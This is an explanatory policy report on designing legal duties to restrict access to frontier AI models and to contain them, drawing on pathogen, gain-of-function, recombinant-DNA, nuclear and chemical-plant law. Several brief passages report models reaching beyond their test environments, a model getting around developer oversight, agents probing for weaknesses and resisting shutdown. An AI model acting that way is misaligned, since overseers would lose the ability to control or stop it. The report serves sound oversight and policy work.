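# Designing legal duties to restrict access to capable AI systems and to contain them

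## What access and containment duties are

A restraint duty is a legal obligation to hold back something dangerous. Laboratories that keep deadly pathogens and operators that hold nuclear material have had such duties for decades. Since 2024, legislators in Europe and a few American states have started to write related duties for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called "frontier" models in the American statutes.

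An access duty limits who may use, obtain or alter an AI system. A containment duty limits what the system itself can reach or do, and requires someone to keep the ability to stop it. A developer can meet one duty and fail the other. If only ten vetted employees can use a model but its computers are connected to the internet, the model may still break into a stranger's server. Disconnecting the computers would not prevent an employee from walking out with a copy on a drive.

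The US government imposed an access duty in June 2026, when it issued an export-control directive that closed two models made by the developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, to people who are not US citizens, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a containment duty by requiring covered companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut their systems down. A memo by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists the act among the bills that lawmakers plan to push in 2027.

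### Three meanings of "access"

Legislators and officials use the word "access" for three different things, and a careless drafter can end up regulating the wrong one.

The word "access" is used in three senses. The first is people's access to an AI system, which access duties govern. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts "unauthorized access to" a model's inner parameters as a reportable incident if death or injury results. The second is a system's access to the outside world, which containment duties govern. The White House used this sense in December 2026 when it said that companies would work to ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The third, usually called inspection access, is a regulator's or evaluator's right to examine a developer's systems and records. Under the Illinois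 act, for example, an auditor must receive access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

Duties to restrict access are in tension with inspection, since every inspector is one more person who can leak or steal something. The Illinois legislators compromised by giving the auditor access to the materials but letting the developer forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the premises.

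### What there is to restrain

An AI model is a program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its developer trains it on large amounts of data instead of writing its behavior line by line. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs. The weights matter most for access and containment duties because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Since the weights are stored as a file, a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the owner may not notice.

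Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, not the speed at which it was done. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Illinois counts later rounds of training as well as the original run.

The way a developer releases a model determines how much control it keeps. With a hosted service, the weights stay on computers the developer owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse users, keep records, block certain answers or shut the service down. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. An access duty can then only work before publication, because no legal order can recover all the copies afterwards.

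An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Containment matters most for agents because they can act on other computers directly, while a model that only answers questions can do harm mostly through the people who read its answers.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the model ever goes on sale. Legislators can easily overlook it when drafting a law. In the Illinois act, "deploy" covers only making a model available to a third party, so legislators had to address internal use separately. The act requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

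### The parts of a duty

A legal duty has seven parts that a drafter must settle, or leave unsettled at some cost. Here is an invented duty that contains all of them:

> A developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations shall store the model's weights only on computers accessible solely to employees named on a written list. The developer shall have an independent auditor confirm this every year and shall pay up to $1 million for each breach. The regulator shall reconsider the 10^26 threshold every two years.

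| Part | In the invented duty | What the drafter could have chosen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the fact that brings someone under the duty | Training with more than 10^26 operations | A dangerous capability found in tests; the developer's revenue; release to the public |
| Duty-holder | The developer that trained the model | The cloud company that stores it; anyone who holds a copy |
| Required conduct | Storing the weights on restricted computers | Preventing theft by any means; writing and following a security plan |
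| Precision | "A written list of named employees" | "Persons with a legitimate need" |
| Proof | A yearly independent audit | The developer's own report; a government inspection |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million for each breach | An order to stop using the model; criminal penalties |
| Revision | The regulator reconsiders the figure every two years | No change until the legislature amends the law |

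Changing one part of a duty affects how the other parts work. The written list makes a breach easy to detect, because the auditor only has to compare it with the log of who opened the files. But a developer could list all 3,000 of its employees and still comply. If the duty instead limited access to "persons with a legitimate need", listing every employee would probably be a breach, and the auditor would have to judge whether each of the 3,000 had such a need.

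The sentence also places the duty only on whoever trained the model, so it does not bind a thief who copies the weights or a company that lawfully buys a copy. Only a handful of models had passed the trigger of 10^26 operations by mid-2026, but analysts cited in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Without the revision clause, a duty meant for the few most advanced models would gradually cover many ordinary ones.

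The invented sentence imposes only an access duty. A model on those restricted computers could still send commands to other machines. A drafter who wanted containment would have to add it, perhaps by requiring that an employee be able to cut the model's connections within one minute.

Real statutes rarely put these parts so close together. The Illinois act puts the trigger and the duty-holder in its definitions, the required conduct and the audit in a later section, and the penalties (up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one) after that. It provides for revision through a yearly report, starting in 2029, in which a state agency recommends any changes.

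### Three forms of required conduct

Required conduct can itself take three forms. Take a single aim, keeping thieves away from the weights:

- Prescribed measures: "Keep the weights on computers with no internet connection."
- A prescribed result, which lawyers call a performance-based duty: "Let no unauthorized person obtain a copy of the weights."
- A prescribed planning process, or management-based duty: "Work out how someone could steal the weights, write a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan."

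Prescribing specific security measures requires legislators to know what works and to keep that knowledge current as thieves learn. A performance-based duty leaves the method to the developer, who usually understands its own computers better than any legislator. But compliance with such a duty is hard to prove, because a theft of weights may stay hidden for months, and if the duty is meant to prevent a disaster, evidence of a breach comes only when the disaster happens.

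The management-based form avoids both problems, but it can let developers set their own standard of safety. In Illinois, for example, a large developer must from 2028 "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally might get around the developer's oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, but the act sets no level of safety that the framework must reach. A developer can therefore comply easily by promising little, and an auditor who checks compliance with a thin framework may have little to object to.

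Legislators have mostly taken this approach anyway. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary commitments and found that all of them call for a written safety framework. The more demanding American proposals failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has that provision. So most of the enacted American law on the subject requires developers to plan how they will restrain their models, but says much less about which restraints they must adopt.

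A duty can prescribe a measure or a result, and either can be vague or exact. For example, "encrypt the weights appropriately" is a vague requirement to take a measure, while "restore control of the model within ten minutes" is an exact requirement to achieve a result.

### What is in force in December 2026

Four laws matter most here:

- The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is in force and has a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models, a tenth of the American figure.
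- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028.

To prepare for enforcement, New York has opened a portal where large developers must register, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

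The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Bills and discussion drafts in Congress, some with support from both parties, range from mandatory audits and emergency suspension orders to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which may speed up legislation, but Republicans still hold the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on December 4, found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers also haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override the state laws.

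Federal measures are largely voluntary. Five developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, test their models before release. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies pledged to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three.

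One of the promised controls is a containment measure, under which companies should ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems or enter them in unintended ways. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. Trump called the accord morally binding. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves room for turning the measures into law later.

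The accord gained deadlines on December 3, when officials met the companies again. The White House statement, carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, commits the companies to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

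Of the seven parts of a duty, the accord has duty-holders, some required conduct and a kind of proof, but no sanction. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord specifies no single method of testing, so two auditors could examine quite different things and both report success. Still, if the companies keep to the date, outside auditors will be at work a year before the first compulsory audits begin in Illinois.

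### Place and capability

The older duties of restraint depend heavily on physical location. An official can inspect a laboratory, count what is in a vault, and stop a shipment at a border. The new state laws also depend on location, but more loosely. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. On Mondaq's reading, the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

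But the danger of a model depends on what it can do, and more training, a new tool or a new connection can change that while the weights stay on the same machine. Some legislators have tried to write the danger itself into the definition. In the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill of September 2026, the marks of superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. An inspector cannot see any of these by looking at a building, so it is unclear whether law built around places can follow a risk that depends on what a system can do.

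## How laws on pathogens, engineered organisms and nuclear material impose restraint

Legislators who want to restrain AI systems can borrow from several older legal regimes, which identify their hazards in different ways. American law lists dangerous pathogens by name and measures nuclear material in grams. Rules on engineered organisms mostly depend on the technique a scientist used to make the organism. The former federal program for chemical plants depended on which chemicals a plant stored. How a law identifies its hazard largely determines what an inspector can check afterwards and which dangers the law will miss.

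### Pathogens: a list of names

The US government calls the pathogens and toxins it controls most tightly "select agents". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly regulate them. The rules for agents that threaten people, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the Code of Federal Regulations, cover a list of agents. In August 2026 the list had 36 entries that endanger people, including Ebola virus and ricin, and eight more, including anthrax, that endanger both people and animals. Thirteen of the 44 are in Tier 1, which carries the heaviest security duties. Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration, though a clinic that finds one in a patient's sample normally has seven days to destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

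A list of names alone would be easy to get around, since a laboratory can build some viruses from their genetic material. The rules therefore also cover DNA and RNA that "can produce infectious forms" of a listed virus, which adds a test of capability to the list. They cover only the molecules, so emailing a text file of the same genetic sequence does not count as a transfer under these rules. That gap may be tolerable in biology, because turning a file into a virus takes equipment, materials and skill, but a law on AI models needs to control the file itself.

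The rules also exempt small quantities of toxins. A principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. The limit applies to each investigator, so two colleagues with 0.9 milligrams of botulinum toxin each are both exempt, although their laboratory holds 1.8 milligrams. Anyone who transfers an exempt amount must still record who the recipient is and what "legitimate need" the recipient claims. No quantity of a living agent is exempt, because a laboratory can grow more of a bacterium from a very small sample, whereas a toxin does not multiply.

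The duties for a listed agent depend heavily on place and on named people. A certificate covers one physical location (a room, a building or a group of buildings), particular agents and particular activities, for at most three years. The holder needs approval before changing any of these, and must appoint a Responsible Official who is physically present at the site. Each person with access needs government approval, which follows a background check by the Attorney General and lasts at most three years. Access includes the "ability to gain possession" of an agent, so a technician who holds the freezer key needs approval even if they have never opened the freezer.

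The security duties combine all three forms of required conduct. The laboratory must write and follow a security plan based on the risks of its own site, and the plan must be "sufficient to safeguard" the agent against theft, loss or release. The rules also list fixed measures, such as locked freezers and escorts for cleaners, but let a laboratory substitute anything that gives equal or greater security. The measures become more specific for more dangerous agents. Tier 1 agents need at least three security barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to hold an intruder until they come. Smallpox needs four barriers, including a perimeter fence, and anyone who handles it unescorted needs a Top Secret clearance.

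Laboratories prove compliance by keeping inventories, logs of everyone who enters and records of yearly drills. Government inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it has already recovered the agent. If the government suspends or revokes a registration, the holder must stop all use at once, and a revocation stays in force during an appeal.

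Even so, the regime has failed in ways that locks and background checks could not have prevented. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that were not listed in any inventory. In 2015, the Defense Department disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years shipped live anthrax to other laboratories, believing that radiation had killed it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that the select agent program had counted 10 incidents of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015, and that GAO had found 11 more. Since 2017, the rules have required a laboratory to confirm by testing that its method kills the agent before treating the material as exempt. GAO also found in 2017 that the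 program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, because the two agencies that run it also run registered laboratories.

The list is also slow to change. CDC must review it every two years, but the agency opened the docket for one review in 2020 and did not finish until December 2024, when it issued the final rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*. The government can move faster in an emergency. In November 2021 it added hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses to the list and required advance approval for any experiment that would create one.

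### Risky research: the expected result

A list of controlled pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made yet. US research funding policy is meant to close this gap with rules based on what an experiment is likely to produce. The experiments at issue are usually called gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties.

A 2024 version of the policy combined two older review systems. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. This version already considered the expected results of an experiment, but its larger category covered only work on specified groups of agents. On May 5, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The office missed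 the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 28, 2026. In the meantime, Trump's order suspended federal funding for the most worrying experiments.

The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as research that meets two conditions. First, the research aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, letting it infect new hosts and making it resistant to treatment. Second, it is capable of causing serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes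 can still receive federal funding, but an independent body must review it first.

The select agent rules cover a laboratory that stores Ebola virus without changing it, but may well miss one that alters an obscure animal virus so that it is likely to spread between people. The funding policy does the reverse. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy as shifting the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes about risky experiments, welcomes the change, arguing in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might try.

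The drawback is that someone must predict the result, starting with the scientist applying for funding. The investigator must state in writing whether the proposed work meets the definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application. The funding agency checks the answers, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. The policy counts an outcome as possible if relevant experts would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but experts could reasonably disagree about what that means. Because predictions can be wrong, investigators must keep checking as they work. If an experiment may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. They can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to recognize and report such a change.

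The White House's high-risk life sciences policy binds only institutions that receive federal funding, though others are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. It also mostly exempts purely computational work, even work that designs a new pathogen, until someone plans to make the organism. The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI is changing biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with an outright ban. There is no record yet of how well the policy works, since institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

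### Engineered organisms: altering what might escape

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and in 1974 a committee of scientists called for a pause in some of the work. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers discussed how to resume it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most experiments go ahead under containment that matched their estimated risk, with stricter protection at first and adjustments as scientists learned more. It also recommended postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because no existing laboratory could contain them safely enough.

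The statement distinguishes physical from biological containment. Physical containment surrounds the organism with barriers such as air locks, filters and sealed cabinets. Biological containment means altering or choosing the organism so that it can barely survive outside the laboratory, for example by using bacteria that need a nutrient they cannot get in nature. Scientists also choose a vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new genes, that cannot easily move into other organisms. If a physical barrier fails, for example because a flask breaks, the bacteria should still die. The conference expected biological barriers to contribute most to limiting the spread of the new DNA. It also warned researchers to test "disarmed" organisms rigorously before relying on them.

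NIH turned these ideas into its Guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which institutions must follow as a condition of NIH funding. The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from BL1, an ordinary laboratory with a sink for washing hands, up to BL4. NIH also certifies particular weakened organisms under the Guidelines. In the most thoroughly weakened class, no more than one cell in 100 million may be able to perpetuate the new DNA under conditions meant to resemble nature.

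Researchers can partly trade physical containment against biological containment. Under the 2024 version of the NIH Guidelines, scientists may copy the genes for certain potent toxins either in a BL2 laboratory with a specially weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* or in a stricter BL3 laboratory with an ordinary laboratory strain.

The safeguards also loosened with experience, as the conference had hoped. Many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* are now exempt from the Guidelines. NIH is considering a much larger change and in August 2026 published a draft replacement, *Request for Comment* (2026), taking comments until October 19. The current Guidelines apply to work that uses recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, but the draft would cover biohazards in general, including unaltered natural pathogens. It would also let an institution's own committee approve weaker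 containment for moderately dangerous agents, according to NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026). Every such reduction now needs NIH approval. For the more dangerous agents, NIH would still decide the first time.

European law imposes similar requirements, regardless of who funds the research. EU Directive 2009/41/EC requires anyone who uses genetically modified micro-organisms in containment to assess the risk and place the work in one of four classes. If the right class is in doubt, the user must normally apply the stricter measures. Users need the authorities' consent before starting the most hazardous work, but they can begin low-risk work in premises already notified to the authorities. Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 follow the same pattern and define contained use by its barriers, which may be physical, chemical or biological.

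Classifying work and requiring consent for it doesn't ensure that equipment is maintained. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed research site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains. A public research institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and they and the government had argued for years about who should pay to replace the drains. A separate law on animal pathogens covered the virus, but the failure could have happened under any containment rule. A containment duty risks the same result if it doesn't make clear who is responsible for shared equipment.

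### Nuclear material: a weight and an imagined attacker

Nuclear law can use weight as a trigger because a bomb requires a minimum amount of material. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses private companies that hold it. The strictest security rules apply to what is called a formula quantity, also known as Category I. NRC's *Formula quantity* gives the calculation:

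> grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A formula quantity is 5,000 grams or more of nuclear material, counting each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 grams of uranium-235. Uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to at least 20%, which excludes ordinary reactor fuel.

A site with 3,000 grams of uranium-235 and 900 grams of plutonium would fall under the strictest rules, Category I, although neither amount would reach the threshold alone. The threshold is 5,000 grams for uranium-235 and 2,000 grams for plutonium. When a site holds both, each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams, so the total here is 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250 grams. If the company moved 101 grams of plutonium elsewhere, the total would fall to 4,997.5 grams and the site would leave Category I, though the danger would hardly have changed. Lower categories make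 this change less abrupt by imposing lighter security duties on smaller amounts, and general reporting and record-keeping begin at one gram, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

The weight of the nuclear material determines whether the strictest rules apply, but the protection required depends on a "design basis threat", an imagined attacker whom the site must be able to defeat. The public version in NRC's regulations describes a well-trained and determined group, willing to kill or be killed, which may use force, stealth or deception and may have help from an insider. NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers confidential. A license holder can choose its own fences, guards and alarms as long as the whole system works against that attacker. This is a performance duty, but unlike a bare order to prevent theft, it comes with a test. NRC stages mock attacks, so it can find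 a breach of this duty before anything is stolen. It can also update the imagined attacker as real ones change, and it added cyberattacks in 2007.

A 2012 break-in showed that a protection system can be weaker in use than on paper. That July, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outside of a building full of highly enriched uranium. Y-12 belongs to the Energy Department, which has its own security rules, also based on an imagined attacker, one far stronger than these three amateurs. The department's inspector general found that an important camera had been out of order for months and that guards had become used to false alarms.

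The formula quantity in the Code of Federal Regulations was unchanged as of July 2026. Other parts of nuclear security law may soon change, because a May 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations, including its reactor security rules, by late 2026.

### Chemical plants: eighteen goals and an expiry date

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) came closest to pure performance regulation. From 2007, any facility with more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department identified the high-risk sites and sorted them into four tiers. Each of those sites then wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, such as guarding the perimeter, checking staff and protecting computers. Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan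 because it included or lacked a particular measure, such as a fence, but the department could still find that the plan fell short of the standards.

Reviewing these plans takes time because each one is different. GAO estimated in 2013 that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 plans, although it later sped up. The trigger also had a weakness, because the department relied on companies to report themselves. In April 2013, a fertilizer plant in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The plant held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold but had never filed a report, so the department did not know about it.

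The program ended because Congress let its legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The department immediately lost the power to require plans, inspect sites or check workers' names against the terrorist watchlist. Expiry dates can force legislators to reconsider an outdated duty, as AI duties will certainly need. But if the duty lapses automatically on that date, one missed vote can end the whole regime. A drafter could instead keep the old duty in force until a new one replaces it, much as the suspension of gain-of-function funding covered the gap between two policies.

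### What carries over to software that can be copied

For the purposes of restraint, model weights are more like a pathogen than plutonium. If a thief takes 900 grams of plutonium, the next count comes up 900 grams short. A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory shows only that the developer still has its own copy. A threshold for the number of copies would be pointless, since a thief needs only one. Pathogen rules have a milder form of this problem, because inventories count containers and a thief could take a drop from a vial without changing the count. Laboratory entry logs are more useful for AI than inventories, and the equivalent would be a record of every person or program that reads or moves the weights.

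The compute threshold in the American AI laws is a quantity, but unlike the nuclear formula, it reflects how a developer made the model, as the recombinant DNA trigger does for organisms. It is a weak indicator of how much dangerous capability anyone now holds. NIH's technique trigger lasted about fifty years before the agency proposed replacing it with one based on hazard. A compute trigger will probably become outdated sooner, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of training.

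A certificate for one physical location would also suit AI poorly, because a developer may run the same weights in several data centers at once and move them overnight. Background checks are easier to apply to AI, at least for the fairly small group of people who can access the weights. They make little sense for the millions who only send questions to a hosted model.

The select agent definition of access is worth copying because it would include a cloud company's system administrator who could open the weights but never has. AI agents raise a problem that no laboratory has had to face. An agent that a developer has given a password to the weight store has the ability to gain possession, but the rules provide for approving only human individuals. An AI statute would have to make someone answerable for that password or forbid giving it to an agent.

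Two other clauses about pathogens suit AI well. The first covers genetic material from which someone can produce a listed virus. An AI equivalent would cover partial copies, compressed versions and saved stages of training from which someone could cheaply rebuild the covered model. The second lets the government exempt a weakened strain after reviewing scientific evidence that it poses no severe threat, but the duties return if anyone restores its virulence. A legislator could similarly exempt a model after its developer has removed a dangerous ability, and reimpose the duties if further training restores it. The live anthrax shipments are a reason to require a proper test before granting the exemption, since the Army laboratory believed its samples were dead.

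The rule that scientists must stop when an experiment becomes dangerous would be useful in AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only during or after training. The rule would work only if they tested the model during training. AI researchers have less shared experience to draw on when predicting what another month of training will add than biologists have when predicting what a given change to a virus is likely to do.

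Biological containment, which weakens an organism so that it is unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, is the most attractive idea to borrow for AI but probably the least reliable. NIH lets laboratories trade physical containment against the use of weakened bacterial strains. A law could similarly let developers trade physical containment, such as disconnecting a model from the internet, against training the model to lack certain skills or refuse certain tasks. But NIH can quantify a weakened bacterium's chance of survival because the bacterium does not look for a way around its weakness. A capable agent that meets an obstacle may try another route, and a person who has the weights can train the refusals away. Until tests can measure how well such limits hold under deliberate pressure, a drafter has little basis for relaxing physical containment in exchange for them.

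The design basis threat transfers well to access duties, since a statute or regulator can describe the thief a developer must be able to stop, and the regulator can send testers to play that part. For containment, the description would have to include the model, because an AI agent, unlike plutonium in a vault, can search its surroundings for weaknesses. The regulator would therefore have to update the description each time the developer trained a more capable model.

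## Choosing between a fixed rule and a flexible standard

An order to keep model weights on computers with no internet connection is a rule. Lawmakers fix its content in advance, and an inspector can spot a breach without weighing the circumstances. An order to take reasonable care against theft is a standard. Nobody knows exactly what it requires until a developer, a regulator or a court applies it to a particular case. The choice is awkward for drafters of AI laws because a rule may go out of date within a year, while a standard lets the companies it is supposed to restrain decide much of what it requires.

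### What precision costs

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers who write a rule decide what people must do before anyone acts, while a standard leaves much of that decision to a court or regulator afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem and settle the details. A standard costs more each time someone has to follow or apply it, because companies pay lawyers to predict what it requires and a court has to examine the facts afresh.

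Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. If thousands of businesses throw away the same hazardous chemical, a government can study it once and tell them all how to handle it. Doing the same for a chemical that only one laboratory uses would probably not be worth the effort.

Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose a rule on the security of model weights costs $20 million to write and $0.5 million per application, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $3.5 million per application. An application is any occasion on which someone must work out what the law requires, such as a developer planning a release or a court hearing a case. For *n* applications, in millions of dollars:

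> rule = 20 + 0.5*n*
>
> standard = 2 + 3.5*n*

The two cost the same when 3*n* = 18, which means six applications.

| Applications in a year | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $23 million | $23 million |
| 10 | $25 million | $37 million |
| 10, if lawmakers must rewrite the rule once | $45 million | $37 million |

The last row assumes that rewriting the rule costs as much as writing it did. If lawmakers could revise it for less than $12 million, the rule would still be cheaper than the standard.

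These figures leave out the harm that a badly chosen duty lets through, which for frontier AI could easily outweigh everything else. In the last row, the standard saves $8 million. If it made a $5 billion accident 0.16 percentage points more likely than the rule would, the extra expected harm would cancel that saving. Kaplow also pointed out that people are more likely to learn and follow a rule that is easy to look up than a standard they have to guess at.

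### Why a clear rule can still be a bad one

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver distinguished three qualities that people tend to group together as clarity. A duty is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it to their own situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behavior lawmakers want.

Diver's example was a duty to keep unsafe pilots out of the cockpit. A ban on flying commercial aircraft after age 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy 61-year-olds and lets sick 45-year-olds fly. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident matches the purpose better in principle, but two doctors could disagree about the same pilot. A detailed medical formula could be transparent and fairly congruent, though a pilot might need an expert to apply it.

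The philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that any rule gives the wrong result in some cases because it relies on a generalization. A restaurant owner might ban dogs because they often annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive, since it does nothing about other nuisances. A rule that model weights must stay offline has both faults. It burdens a developer whose model is harmless, and it doesn't stop theft by an employee.

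Schauer argued that lawmakers may sensibly accept some wrong results from a rule if they distrust the people who would otherwise decide case by case. This matters for AI because the person who first decides what a standard requires usually works for the developer.

In a later article, *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argued that rules and standards grow more alike in use. Officials add exceptions to rules that produce absurd results, and they turn standards into checklists to save effort. If he is right, a standard of "reasonable care" over model weights will probably become a checklist eventually, and a drafter should at least consider who will write it.

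### When an order to plan makes sense

The American state laws mostly require developers to write a safety plan and follow it. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain when this approach makes sense. Requiring a particular precaution works best when companies are similar enough for it to suit them all, and requiring a result works best when regulators can measure it at reasonable cost. If companies differ and results are hard to measure, requiring companies to plan may be the best option. Food safety is a standard example, because inspectors cannot test every fish for bacteria but can check whether a processor has identified where contamination might occur and taken steps to prevent it.

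Coglianese and Lazer also warned that companies may plan badly if the public's interests differ from their own, so someone in government still has to check. Some evidence suggests that planning duties can work. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that those under state planning requirements reduced their toxic releases more than others did. The effect lasted up to six years. But a plant that wastes fewer chemicals often saves money, so planning may simply have shown managers what was already in their interest. Restricting a model, by contrast, is more likely to reduce its developer's sales.

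The two conditions also support different duties for access and containment. A regulator can stage mock thefts of model weights, as the NRC stages mock attacks on nuclear sites, so a duty to achieve a result is feasible for access. It is much harder to test whether a model would escape its developer's control in circumstances nobody has anticipated, so the case for a planning duty is stronger for containment.

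### Few developers but many decisions

Under Kaplow's analysis, a rule could cost less than a standard for frontier AI because each developer may have to apply the law many times a year. This could be true even though only a handful of companies train the largest models and the technology changes quickly, both of which seem to favor a standard. Suppose five developers each produce four models a year, and must decide separately whether each one is safe to release and safe to use internally. They would apply the law 40 times. With the invented figures above, the standard would cost $142 million and the rule $40 million. Even if lawmakers had to rewrite the rule five times that year, at full cost each time, it would cost $140 million, still slightly less than the standard.

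Rapid change is a better argument for standards, mainly because updating rules is slow rather than because it is expensive. The CDC took more than four years to finish one review of its list of pathogens. While officials rewrite a rule, the old version stays in force, and a developer can comply with it while doing something dangerous that no one foresaw when it was written. A duty of reasonable care covers new methods of theft as soon as they appear.

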